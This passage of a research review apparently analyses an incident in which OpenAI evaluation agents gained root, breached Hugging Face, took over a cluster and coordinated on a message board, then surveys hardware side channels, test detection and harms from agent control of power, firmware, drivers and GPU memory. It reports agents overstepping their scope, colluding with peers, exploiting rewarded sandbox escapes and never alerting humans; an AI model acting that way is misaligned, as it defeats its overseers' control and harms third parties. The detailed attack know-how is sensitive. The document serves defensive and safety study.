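The delay in stopping the evaluation on 19 July probably also allowed the agents to take the two deepest layers. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. The agents gained root on the worker node at 15:59 and were starting their own privileged jobs on the cluster by 16:35.

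In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 areas of the package service that agents had used for messages. They also found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI has a system that monitors the reasoning models write out before they act, but it did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods with this incident in mind before making this estimate, so it is weaker evidence of how well those methods would catch something new.

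### Why the agents did it

OpenAI puts much of the blame on tasks that agents could not solve but kept attempting. The benchmark had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of them (22%). Such tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solvable tasks. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. These two explanations are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task keeps working until its budget runs out.

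Training had made this worse. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser ran with root privileges, used this to give itself root access, changed the time and received a positive reward. This kind of probing became more common over one training run that contributed to the model. Agents communicated without authorisation about as often as before, but serious cases, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply.

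The agents also influenced each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A different agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. The reviewers found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

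Wijk and colleagues agree that some of the tasks were impossible. They cite an estimate from the benchmark's developers that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which is more than the 22% OpenAI's models never solved. The figures could both be right, because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it. The reviewers could not check OpenAI's explanation about training because it was outside their agreed scope.

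The accounts differ more on what agents wanted from Hugging Face. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for test solutions, and its technical report still describes the attack mainly as a search for answers. The reviewers had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled about 60% as mainly wanting to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The reviewers did not check these labels closely and note that the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI's shorter summary of 26 August gives the scorer more weight, so the accounts now differ largely in emphasis. The difference still affects the remedy, because keeping solutions off the internet would not have stopped an agent that already had its flag and wanted to know how OpenAI would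 grade it.

Some security engineers consider the agents' motives irrelevant. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a failure of security operations, because OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but connected them all to one service with network access. This is a fair criticism of the design, and OpenAI has since moved its riskier workloads into stronger sandboxes. But a conventional program in the same sandbox would not have searched for a way out, or found a new one a day after the tests resumed.

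### What the agents did not control

OpenAI's technical report records no change to firmware, power settings or performance counters, and it doesn't mention management controllers. Root access on a physical server would have let the agents reach many of these, but the cluster ran on a cloud provider's managed service, where a node is usually itself a virtual machine. If that was the case here, the provider's hypervisor still separated the agents from the hardware. They also had no evident reason to try to reach it, since neither a flag nor the scorer was likely to be in a server's firmware. The incident therefore doesn't show whether agents like these could take over the hardware if a task gave them a reason to try.

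The cluster they took over at OpenAI was also on the tool side. Neither OpenAI nor the reviewers describe an agent reaching the inference servers, copying model weights or changing how a model ran. OpenAI could still shut the models down, and it locked away the research model's weights within days. An agent that controlled the inference servers might have been able to prevent this.

The agents were trying to pass a test, and controlling machines was a means to that. There is no sign that they pursued control for its own sake. The case of the ROME agent bears more directly on whether an agent would take computing power for other purposes.

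The incident is also poor evidence about how often released products would behave this way, because the agents ran without the instructions, filters and reviews that OpenAI uses for its customers. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the company's production instructions and software cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But even a small rate could matter across tens of thousands of agents, and on the message board a single agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others.

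## What can an agent learn by observing the hardware?

An agent with ordinary access to a shared GPU may be able to work out what kind of AI model another team is running on it. An agent that controls the layer beneath other people's software may be able to recover their encryption keys or the prompts they send to a model. Security researchers have done both, almost always with programs they wrote themselves. An agent that can write and run code could use similar programs, so these studies are a reasonable guide to what it could learn with a given level of access.

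### Why shared hardware leaks

Programs on the same machine share its hardware and can slow each other down. When one program loads data into a shared cache, the processor's fast local memory, it may push out another program's data. The second program then takes slightly longer to fetch its data again. By timing the delay, it can detect that the first program was active and sometimes which part of the cache it used. Delays also occur when programs use main memory or the links between chips at the same time. Programs also share a power budget, so heavy work by one can lower the clock frequency for the others.

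This leakage can happen even when the machine's access controls work correctly. The kernel can stop a program from reading another program's memory, but it can't easily stop a program from measuring how long its own work takes. Giving every program its own hardware would remove most of the leakage, but people share machines to avoid that expense. The same effects make both side channels and covert channels possible.

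### Performance counters

Performance counters can reveal what a program does almost instruction by instruction. Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) found in *CounterSEVeillance* that under SEV-SNP, AMD's trusted execution environment for whole virtual machines, the hypervisor could still monitor 228 kinds of counter event while a protected machine ran. By interrupting the machine after each instruction and reading the counters, they could tell which branch a program had taken at each decision.

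That was enough to recover a long private key (RSA-4096) from a single digital signature in under eight minutes, and the attack worked on all ten keys they tried. They also attacked the six-digit codes that people use to log in, and needed 31 guesses on average to find the right code out of a million possible values.

AMD had assumed that counters could reveal which code was running but not the data it handled. AMD's reply, *Performance Counter Side Channel* (2024), confirms that SEV-SNP does not protect the counters. It advises programmers to avoid code whose path depends on a secret, and announces a feature to hide the counters from the hypervisor, starting with Zen 5 processors. AMD's later notice, *SNPeek*, confirms that Zen 5 has this feature. Operators of older machines could switch the counters off, but TU Graz, the university where most of the researchers work, points out that cloud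 companies need them to monitor performance. Some security software also uses them to detect malicious programs.

An agent would need control of the hypervisor to repeat this attack. The GPU counters that NVIDIA closed to ordinary users could also expose data that other applications were processing on the GPU, according to NVD's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. A team that opens the counters so that an agent can tune GPU programs may therefore expose other applications' data to the agent. NVIDIA's newest drivers offer a permission that covers only a program's own activity, which should be enough for much of this tuning.

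### Power and temperature

A chip's power draw depends on the instructions it executes and, very slightly, on the data it processes, because switching a bit between 0 and 1 takes energy. Attackers once needed physical probes to measure power draw. In 2020, *PLATYPUS* (Lipp, Kogler and colleagues) showed that software could measure it on Intel processors, which report their energy use through an interface called RAPL that Linux let any user read.

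Measurements of energy use were enough to tell instructions apart and to partly tell how many bits in a number were ones. After many measurements, a program with no special rights recovered encryption keys from the Linux kernel and from SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. This took 26 hours on a quiet machine and 277 hours under realistic conditions.

The Linux developers responded by letting only root read the energy figures by default. This does not protect SGX, which is supposed to keep secrets even from root, so Intel changed its processors to add random noise to the figures when SGX is on. In Intel's example, a program uses 169 joules with one set of data and 171 with another. With the noise, the processor may report anything from 165 to 185 joules in either case. Intel revised the method in 2021 and again in 2024.

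GPUs still report power and temperature to ordinary users in many common configurations. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded both on a data-centre GPU while it ran various models. They took only about seven readings a second for two minutes per recording, without administrator rights. From these recordings they identified a model's family with over 89% accuracy on average, and could determine its number of layers and attention heads (two basic features of a model's design). The results held when other programs ran at the same time.

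The agent in the earlier example of a shared GPU server has this access by default. It could perhaps learn what sort of model the other team runs, but in the study, the researchers had recorded each model beforehand and chose from a small set of public models, most of them tiny by current standards. NVIDIA told them that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses, including GPUs divided among several customers. Dividing a GPU's memory and processors does not separate the customers' readings, because the sensors measure the whole chip.

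### Why noise only delays an observer

Chaudhuri and colleagues needed few readings because running different models can change a GPU's power draw by many watts. An encryption key changes a processor's power draw far less, but an observer can find small differences by averaging many readings.

Suppose a chip draws 100 W on average during one task and 100.1 W during another, and an observer wants to know which task is running. Individual readings vary randomly by about 2 W (their standard deviation), so a single reading is almost useless. An average of many readings varies much less. If the readings are independent, its typical error, called the standard error, is

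standard error = noise / √(number of readings)

With 3,600 readings this is 2/60, or 0.033 W, which is a third of the 0.1 W difference. An observer who picks whichever task is closer to the average would now be right about 93% of the time. The number of readings needed for this precision is

(3 × noise / difference)²

so doubling the noise quadruples the number. The time depends on how often the observer can take a reading. The middle column of times uses the rate from the GPU study.

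| Noise in each reading | Readings needed | Time at 1,000 a second | Time at 7 a second | Time at 1 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 W | 900 | 0.9 seconds | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2 W | 3,600 | 3.6 seconds | 9 minutes | 1 hour |
| 4 W | 14,400 | 14.4 seconds | 34 minutes | 4 hours |

Averaging out noise is harder with real measurements. Reading a sensor more often than it updates adds no information. Slow changes, such as a chip warming up, do not average out, so Chaudhuri and colleagues let their GPU cool between recordings. The task also has to continue or repeat for long enough to collect enough readings.

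Adding noise or slowing down the readings delays leakage but doesn't end it, because an observer can collect readings for longer and average them. Intel reports that its noise typically changes power readings by 5–15% over a tenth of a second but by less than 2% over a full second. Administrators use the same readings to manage power, so the readings have to be accurate over longer periods, which also helps a patient observer. In the PLATYPUS study, realistic conditions made the attack take about 11 times as long. Since the time needed grows with the square of the noise, about 3.3 times as much noise would explain this if noise were the only cause.

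An observer with more control can also produce extra readings. In August 2026, AMD (2026) responded to PowerHooK, an attack in which a malicious hypervisor makes a protected virtual machine repeat the same work. The repetition strengthens a weak power signal enough to reveal parts of an encryption key. AMD regards this as a new way to exploit known weaknesses and notes that customers can require a setting that restricts the hypervisor's access to the power readings. Unlike adding noise, removing the readings stops this attack no matter how many times the hypervisor repeats the work.

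### Timing

Blocking access to power readings does not always hide power use. Modern processors change their clock frequency to stay within power and temperature limits, so a calculation that draws more power may run more slowly. In 2022, researchers used this effect in an attack called Hertzbleed. Cryptographers try to write code that takes the same number of steps whatever the key is, but on these processors the time those steps take can still depend on the key. *Hertzbleed Attack*, the researchers' website, describes how they recovered a full key from a server over a network, without access to its power readings.

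SIKE, the encryption scheme attacked in the original work, turned out to be insecure for unrelated reasons. Follow-up work in 2023 found that the same effect also threatened other encryption schemes and could reveal parts of a web page to another site. Intel did not consider the original attack practical outside a laboratory, according to *New Hertzbleed side channel attack affects Intel AMD CPUs*, a notice from Hong Kong's computer emergency centre (HKCERT). Neither Intel nor AMD planned to change its processors. Administrators can turn off the feature that raises the clock frequency, but this makes the machine much slower and does not always stop the leak. In *IOLeak*, a notice about a more recent attack of this kind, AMD again leaves the defence to programmers. Among other measures, it recommends changing keys regularly, which gives an observer less time to average measurements.

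Other timing leaks come from work that a processor starts and then discards. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and begins executing them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor cancels the results, but traces can remain in the caches, where another program may detect them by timing memory accesses. Researchers published the first such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, in 2018 and are still finding new ones.

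*TREVEX* (2026) presents a tool that searches for these leaks automatically, without needing the chip's internal design. Tests on 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin revealed a new leak in the circuit that AMD processors use to divide fractional numbers. A program without special rights, or even a malicious website, can use this leak to obtain data from other programs and the operating system. AMD (2026) rated its severity 2.0 out of 10, because only data that passes through this circuit is at risk and privileged code seldom uses the circuit. The leak affects the first Zen generations of processors, where the operating system can block it by changing a setting.

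A second attack that researchers reported to the manufacturers in February 2026 seems more serious. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* describes how an ordinary program could read the kernel's memory with about 92% accuracy, with all current defences against one major form of Spectre turned on. The exposed data included root's stored password. AMD and the Linux developers issued patches, but Intel did not think the attack warranted one. This kind of leak matters more than most for an agent in a container, because a password or key it observes may let it take control.

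People may also start finding new leaks faster. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents can help discover previously unknown side channels in a widely used phone operating system.

Eight years after Spectre, manufacturers have still not fixed the whole class of leaks, though Sethumadhavan argues in Computer Architecture Today that technical solutions exist. These solutions slow processors down, complicate their design or require several companies to act together, and the companies can reply that nobody has seen a large-scale attack. That reply is partly convincing because most attackers have easier methods, but an agent confined to a well-configured sandbox might not have any.

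### What a language model reveals while it runs

Several recent studies look at leaks from language models themselves. One such leak involves the tokenizer, which splits a prompt into short pieces of text before the model processes it. The tokenizer looks up each piece in a table, so anyone who can see which parts of the table it reads can reconstruct the prompt. *OTRO* (2026) describes an attack called TDXRay, which recovered prompts this way from a virtual machine protected by Intel's trusted execution environment. The recovered prompts were over 90% similar to the originals, although the machine's memory stayed encrypted. The attacker had to control the host. *OTRO* proposes a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text.

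Overall GPU activity reveals much less. *RouteScan* (2026) proposes using such readings to check a model's safety without reading users' prompts, which protects privacy only if the readings don't reveal those prompts. In tests, the readings weren't enough to reconstruct exact prompts or sensitive details. They weakly indicated some medical topics, such as cancer, but even the most confident predictions of these topics were right only about half the time.

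Finer measurements can reveal more. *SparLeak* (2026) demonstrates an attack on models that save time by skipping parts of the text in memory. The text's content affects which parts a model skips, so by measuring memory activity on a shared GPU, the attack could infer properties of a user's prompt and reconstruct words in the model's reply. It kept over 90% of its effectiveness under realistic noise and after changes to the model.

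*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program sharing a GPU with an agent could detect if the agent's instructions told it to ask a person before taking consequential actions. An attacker could use this information to choose which agents to target with prompt injections. The agent ran on a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. The instructions influence which experts the model uses for the text that follows, and therefore how long the GPU is busy. The other program measured this by timing its own small calculations, without access to the agent's prompts or replies.

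When the agent faced actions that nobody had approved, the observer correctly identified its instructions 94% of the time. The observer was still right 89% of the time on tasks where both versions of the instructions led to the same decision, so it could not have identified the version from the decisions alone.

The observer had considerable advantages, though. It knew the model, the tasks and both possible instructions, and had measured each combination beforehand. No third program was using the GPU, and the serving software ran each expert separately instead of batching them. The measurements tripled the agent's typical response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator might notice. Measuring less often reduced the slowdown to about 1.5 times but cut accuracy to 62.5%, not far above chance. The observer learned nothing useful from a different GPU in the same server. The researchers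 recommend enforcing approval in a separate program outside the model, which removes the rule from the calculations that leak it.

### The evolved radio

In all these studies, people had some idea of what they were looking for, but an automated search can also use a physical effect that nobody programmed it to look for. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors. A program generated circuits, built each one on a real board with programmable switches, measured its output and made new variants of the ones that scored best. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles a second.

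Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had become radio receivers, picking up signals from computers in the laboratory and amplifying them. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Layzell had to reward strong output even if it was only noise, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. The radio signals were strong enough, and steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement, to earn a good score.

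Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. In an earlier experiment, some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected to measure them, because current flowed to ground through the instrument. Some of the new oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a nearby soldering iron.

The search selected circuits only by their score and had no representation of radio. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced this result, because its designers would have had to include radio waves in advance. The same limitation could affect safety tests that run in simulated environments. However, the experiment is only weak evidence about AI agents, because Layzell removed the constraints that make ordinary electronics predictable, while digital computers are built to keep stray signals from affecting their results. Physical surroundings affect software mainly through timing,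 faults and sensor readings.

### Could hardware reveal that a model is being tested?

If a model could recognise a safety test, it might behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Test machines may differ from those in everyday use, for example by having fewer users, a different GPU or a more regular load. Even the agent in the shared-server example could see some of these differences.

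Fu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by showing that timing can reveal a hidden setting of an AI system even when the system's decisions don't. But their observer was a separate program that people had built for the purpose. It distinguished two sets of instructions, using labelled measurements of both, rather than distinguishing a test from real use.

To tell test machines from production machines, an agent would need a stable difference between them and a way to learn which readings go with which machines. A model can't directly sense the chip it runs on, so it would have to take the readings with a tool, and they would usually describe the machine hosting the tool, not the inference server. An agent might learn what the readings indicate in two ways, though both are conjecture. If certain readings regularly accompanied a certain kind of scoring, training might reward a model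 for responding to them, much as Layzell's search rewarded circuits for picking up radio signals. Agents could also leave each other notes about what they measured, as OpenAI's agents did about the scorer.

Agents can also find clues much more easily in text. The agents at OpenAI formed their expectations about the scorer by reading the benchmark's paper, and a task's wording or file names may reveal a test long before the hardware does. Evaluators could still check for hardware clues fairly easily by giving an agent the same tasks on test and production machines, hiding the telemetry in half of the runs, and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

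## What harm can follow from control of power, firmware and drivers?

An agent that can change a computer's hardware settings or low-level software can slow the machine down, crash it, make it calculate wrongly or damage it permanently. The harm depends partly on how long a change goes unnoticed, since people can reverse most changes once they find them. Most of the public evidence comes from security research and ordinary hardware faults, so it shows what each kind of access permits rather than how agents tend to use it.

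### Voltage and frequency

A processor's circuits have to finish one small step of work in each clock tick. They switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a higher clock frequency needs more voltage. If the voltage is too low, a circuit may not finish in time, and the processor carries on with a wrong value. Processors therefore normally adjust frequency and voltage together and keep a safety margin.

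That margin costs energy. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

frequency × voltage²

so lowering both by 10% saves about 27% of this power but makes the chip slower. Lowering only the voltage by 10% saves 19% at full speed, provided the chip still calculates correctly.

*Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2019) showed that software can steal encryption keys by lowering a processor's voltage, which many Intel processors allow with root access. The researchers briefly lowered the voltage while another program ran inside SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. This made some multiplications give wrong results, and the researchers worked out the keys from the faulty output of encryption code. SGX encrypts data in memory and checks it for tampering, but these errors arose inside the processor, before the data reached memory. Lowering the voltage too far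 crashed the machine, and chips of the same model failed at different voltages.

Intel (2019) rated the flaw 7.9 out of 10 and released firmware updates for the affected processors, including five generations of its Core series. The updates can switch off software control of the voltage, and a remote party can now check through attestation that it is off. According to PortSwigger's *Turn down the dial, ramp up the hacking*, attackers could not exploit the flaw from a virtual machine, because common hypervisors did not give virtual machines access to the voltage control. The researchers saw no security threat on processors without SGX, since changing the voltage requires root access, which already lets an attacker read nearly everything.

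Plundervolt is mostly no longer a threat as an attack, but an agent that tunes a machine could cause the same kind of error by accident. Suppose someone asks it to save power, and it lowers the voltage until a test fails, then goes back one step. The machine passes the test at that setting, but it may still make mistakes on a hotter day or in a calculation the test didn't include. Capping power or frequency is much safer, because the chip responds by running slower at a voltage that suits the new speed. The simplest remedy is not to let agents change the voltage.

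Too much voltage can destroy a chip. In 2024 Intel traced crashes in its 13th and 14th generation Core processors to the processors setting their own voltage too high. Vumetric's *Raptor Lake microcode limits Intel chips to a mere 1.55 volts* (2024) reported that Intel issued an update to limit the voltage and prevent further damage. The damage to chips that had already degraded was permanent.

### Swings in a data centre's power draw

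Training a large model can make the power draw of a whole data centre rise and fall repeatedly. In each round of training, thousands of GPUs calculate at nearly full power, then pause together to exchange results. During these pauses, the power draw of an NVIDIA H100 falls by 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026). An H100 can draw about 700 W, so the total for a job with 100,000 of them would fall by around 56 MW in each pause and then rise again.

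Power grids have to keep supply and demand equal, and generators need time to adjust when demand changes. Regular swings in demand add a further risk, because generators and long transmission lines have natural frequencies at which they tend to oscillate, and swings at one of those frequencies can make the oscillations grow. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA warn that prolonged swings of this kind could fatigue or break a turbine's shaft. They point to January 2019, when a faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations that stopped only after the plant went offline. The source of those oscillations was about 200 MW, and large training jobs could produce bigger swings.

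Utilities have already measured oscillations from data centres. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a year of measurements by the US utility Dominion. One load rose and fell every 2.5 seconds, which people at first mistook for a stability problem in the grid. Dominion also saw a much faster oscillation that lasted about two hours and came from a data centre's backup power equipment rather than from computing jobs. A sudden loss of load can also cause trouble. In July 2024, about 1.5 GW of data-centre load in Northern Virginia disconnected within seconds, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026).

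On 4 May 2026 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued an alert with seven "essential actions" for grid companies. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that drops and oscillations in large loads happen within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the actions are not mandatory and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* reported that binding standards could take effect in 2027 if the federal energy regulator approves them.

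Data centres can smooth their own load in three places:

| Where | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A program fills the pauses in training with extra calculations | Wastes energy and slows training slightly |
| GPU firmware | The chip limits how fast its power may change and keeps it above a minimum | Needs recent GPUs and can waste energy |
| Power supply in the rack | Stored energy covers the rapid changes | Needs new equipment |

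Choukse and colleagues built a software version of power smoothing that slowed training by less than 5%, but it used many CPU cores. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply that spreads each change in power draw over tens of seconds. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a software method the company uses on its own machines. Oracle says the smoothing hardware in some new NVIDIA racks lasts only one to two years.

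Data centres that rent GPUs to many customers should have a steadier load, because separate jobs rarely pause at the same moment. If the power use of 100 equal jobs swings independently, their combined swing is typically about 10 times that of one job, rather than 100 times. Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rented Oscillations* that this averaging can fail. In their model of a facility where three large jobs with similar rhythms used 40% of the power, the load swung by 29% of its average, even though nobody had coordinated the jobs. The swing was 12% when there were many jobs with widely spread rhythms.

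Someone could also synchronise jobs on purpose. With permission, the researchers varied the load on part of a large supercomputer and detected a change of only 0.2 volts in the mains voltage at their laboratory about 1 km away. Their remedy is to slow some jobs slightly and shift others so that the swings cancel. In a laboratory test, they connected 20 computers to a simulated national grid and scaled up the load to represent a 1 GW facility. Retiming the jobs reduced the typical swing by 84%. Their monitoring method also identifies which jobs contribute most to a swing, but it cannot distinguish an attack from an unlucky combination of ordinary jobs.

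An agent that controls a cluster scheduler could cause a large swing in power demand by starting or pausing many jobs together, without changing any power setting. It could also remove the protection against such swings by mistake. A smoothing program steadies power demand by running calculations whose results nobody uses, so an agent looking for wasted GPU time might delete it. Training would then speed up, and the agent's own measurements would show that improvement but not the harm to the grid.

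Power limits on single GPUs can add up in a similar way. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that raising a cautious limit of 960 W per GPU improved performance by 2–3%. The engineers first confirmed that the facility had spare power. An agent that sees only one server cannot check this, so someone with a view of the whole facility should set the upper limit.

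### Firmware and management controllers

Reinstalling an operating system replaces the software on a computer's disks but not the firmware, which is stored in separate memory chips. Firmware that an attacker has altered still runs before the new operating system starts and can interfere with it. To remove the attacker's changes, the owner has to rewrite the firmware from a trusted copy or replace the part that contains it.

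Management controllers are especially sensitive because each has its own network connection, and administrators use them to reinstall operating systems and change settings on many servers. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* warns that an attacker who takes over one controller can use it to reach all the others.

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's management-controller firmware, that let an attacker bypass the login over a network. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* lists NVIDIA, AMD and Supermicro among the manufacturers that use MegaRAC. Hewlett Packard Enterprise issued updates that month for a line of servers used in AI.

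On 25 June CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first management-controller flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The catalogue entry, reproduced in Thrunt's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Authentication Bypass by Spoofing Vulnerability*, gave US federal agencies until 16 July to apply the manufacturer's remedy or, if none was available, stop using the product. BeyondMachines advised owners to install the update and put the controllers on a separate network that only trusted internal systems can reach. It also warned that an attacker might be able to destroy hardware.

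The problem affects more than one manufacturer. In April, Network World (2026) reported a critical flaw in Cisco's management controller that also gave attackers administrator access without a login. Cisco has released patches.

A separate network is the most useful of these protections against an agent because it works even if the controller has an undiscovered flaw. Without it, an agent confined to an ordinary container could in principle take over the server by reaching the controller through the network. However, on many servers a root user can also communicate with the controller from the server itself, which a separate network doesn't prevent.

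Agents could also damage firmware by accident. If power fails during an update, or the agent picks the wrong version, a device may no longer start. Manufacturers' signatures don't always stop an agent with administrator rights from installing a genuine older version with known flaws.

### Drivers

The kernel normally stops an ordinary program from writing to memory it has no right to use. A driver runs inside the kernel with the kernel's privileges, so a mistaken write by a driver can overwrite the kernel's own data, including the records of what each user may do. This usually crashes the machine, but an attacker who controls what the driver writes may gain administrator access.

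GPU drivers are particularly exposed because every program that uses the GPU has to send them requests, even from inside a container. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced a use-after-free flaw in its display drivers, with a severity score of 8.8. The driver kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, when other data might already have been stored there.

An agent that runs code on a server already has the local access needed to exploit some driver flaws, even if the server is on a closed network. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, on NVIDIA's forum, a customer asked whether servers on a closed network needed the patch, since an attacker would already have to be on the machine. The question is fair if only trusted staff use the servers, but operators who host agents should treat local driver flaws as urgently as flaws that outsiders can reach.

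An agent that writes drivers could introduce errors like this one. Ordinary drivers do not go through the safety check that Linux applies to custom schedulers. Testing a new driver on a separate machine catches many crashes but is less likely to catch an error that appears only when a program sends an unusual request.

### Errors in GPU memory

A program can also corrupt memory even when the driver works correctly. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells packed tightly into rows. If a program accesses one row very rapidly, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Researchers had studied this effect, called Rowhammer, on ordinary computer memory for about a decade before anyone demonstrated it on a separate GPU.

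In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped only eight bits in the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card with error correction off. One of those flips was enough to cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to below 1%, and four other models did about as badly.

A single bit can matter this much because the models stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which form an exponent that sets the size of the number. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That huge number overwhelms the rest of the calculation. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect on accuracy.

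The attack worked when two users took turns on the same GPU and had data in the same part of its memory. It needed no administrator rights. In the earlier example of a shared GPU server, the agent could not directly change anything in the other team's container, but on a vulnerable card it might be able to ruin that team's model. Tests on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080, produced no flipped bits. According to the paper, NVIDIA's method of dividing a GPU into separate memory partitions would also block the attack on other users' data.

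The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. On the A6000, this uses about 6.5% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3–10%. Even this modest slowdown would give an agent that tunes a GPU for speed a reason to turn error correction off, if it had the access rights.

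A year later this advice was no longer enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) flipped about 500 times as many bits per gigabyte on the most vulnerable card as the best earlier GPU attack had. On an A6000 with error correction on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. The damage was partly permanent, since the GPU retires a row of memory after each such error and has only a few spares. Within 18 hours the card reported that it qualified for replacement. They also gained root access to the host computer.

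The team tested error correction only on the A6000, because the provider of the three other vulnerable cards did not let customers turn error correction on. The attack flipped no bits on the newer GPUs the team tried, or on those with HBM, the memory in most data-centre AI chips.

NVIDIA now recommends turning on error correction, restricting which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach, monitoring memory errors and reviewing who shares each GPU, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research. NVIDIA says the memory restriction can block or substantially limit the route to root access. The experiments support only the claim that it limits the route. The restriction stops attacks that rely on common double errors, but the researchers still gained root through a rarer triple error, which the GPU had "corrected" to the wrong value. A driver update can't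 fully solve the problem, and the researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware (The Next Web, *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, 2026).

### Mistakes and sabotage

An agent could easily cause some of these harms by accident, such as by choosing a bad voltage, removing load smoothing or installing the wrong firmware while trying to do its job. Rowhammer is less likely to be accidental, because a program is unlikely to defeat modern memory's defences by chance. A sustained attack on GPU memory would therefore be better evidence of an agent's intentions than a badly chosen setting would.

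Intel's voltage problem shows that people and companies make costly mistakes in this area without AI. When an agent switched off processor cores in the TuxBot tests, the harm was milder, because anyone who notices such a change can reverse it.

An honest agent usually leaves a record of its changes, may report them when asked, and has no reason to choose a fault that is hard to find. A saboteur would look for such a fault, and might make a model slightly less accurate rather than make it fail completely. Tests designed to catch mistakes can miss this. Restricting what an agent can modify works against both mistakes and sabotage, as do backups and copies of the original settings, provided the agent can't change those too.

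Mistakes may do more total harm than attacks because agents will make far more routine changes than hostile ones. A mistake can also spread as widely as an attack if an operator gives many agents the same instructions or copies one agent's settings to a whole fleet. Trying each change on a few machines first limits the damage, but only if the fault appears during the trial.

### Which changes are hardest to undo

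From easiest to hardest to undo, the changes rank roughly as follows. The order is a judgement, and details vary between machines.

| Change | How to undo it | When the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lower power cap or clock frequency | Restore the setting | Within seconds, as lower speed |
| Swings in a data centre's load | Stop or retime the jobs | Within seconds on grid instruments, though finding the cause can take much longer |
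| Flipped bit in a running model | Reload the model from a clean copy | At once if accuracy collapses, otherwise perhaps never |
| Faulty driver | Install a working version and restart | At once if the machine crashes, otherwise perhaps only when someone exploits it |
| Voltage too low | Restore the setting and repeat every calculation it may have affected | At once if the machine crashes, otherwise perhaps never |
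| Altered firmware | Rewrite it from a trusted copy or replace the part | At the next restart if the device fails, otherwise perhaps never |
| Physical damage | Replace the part | From hours to months |

The ranking depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. Reloading the model removes a flipped bit, but if the bit flips during training and the system saves the faulty weights, later versions may inherit the error. A swing in load ends when the jobs causing it stop, but any damage to a turbine remains.

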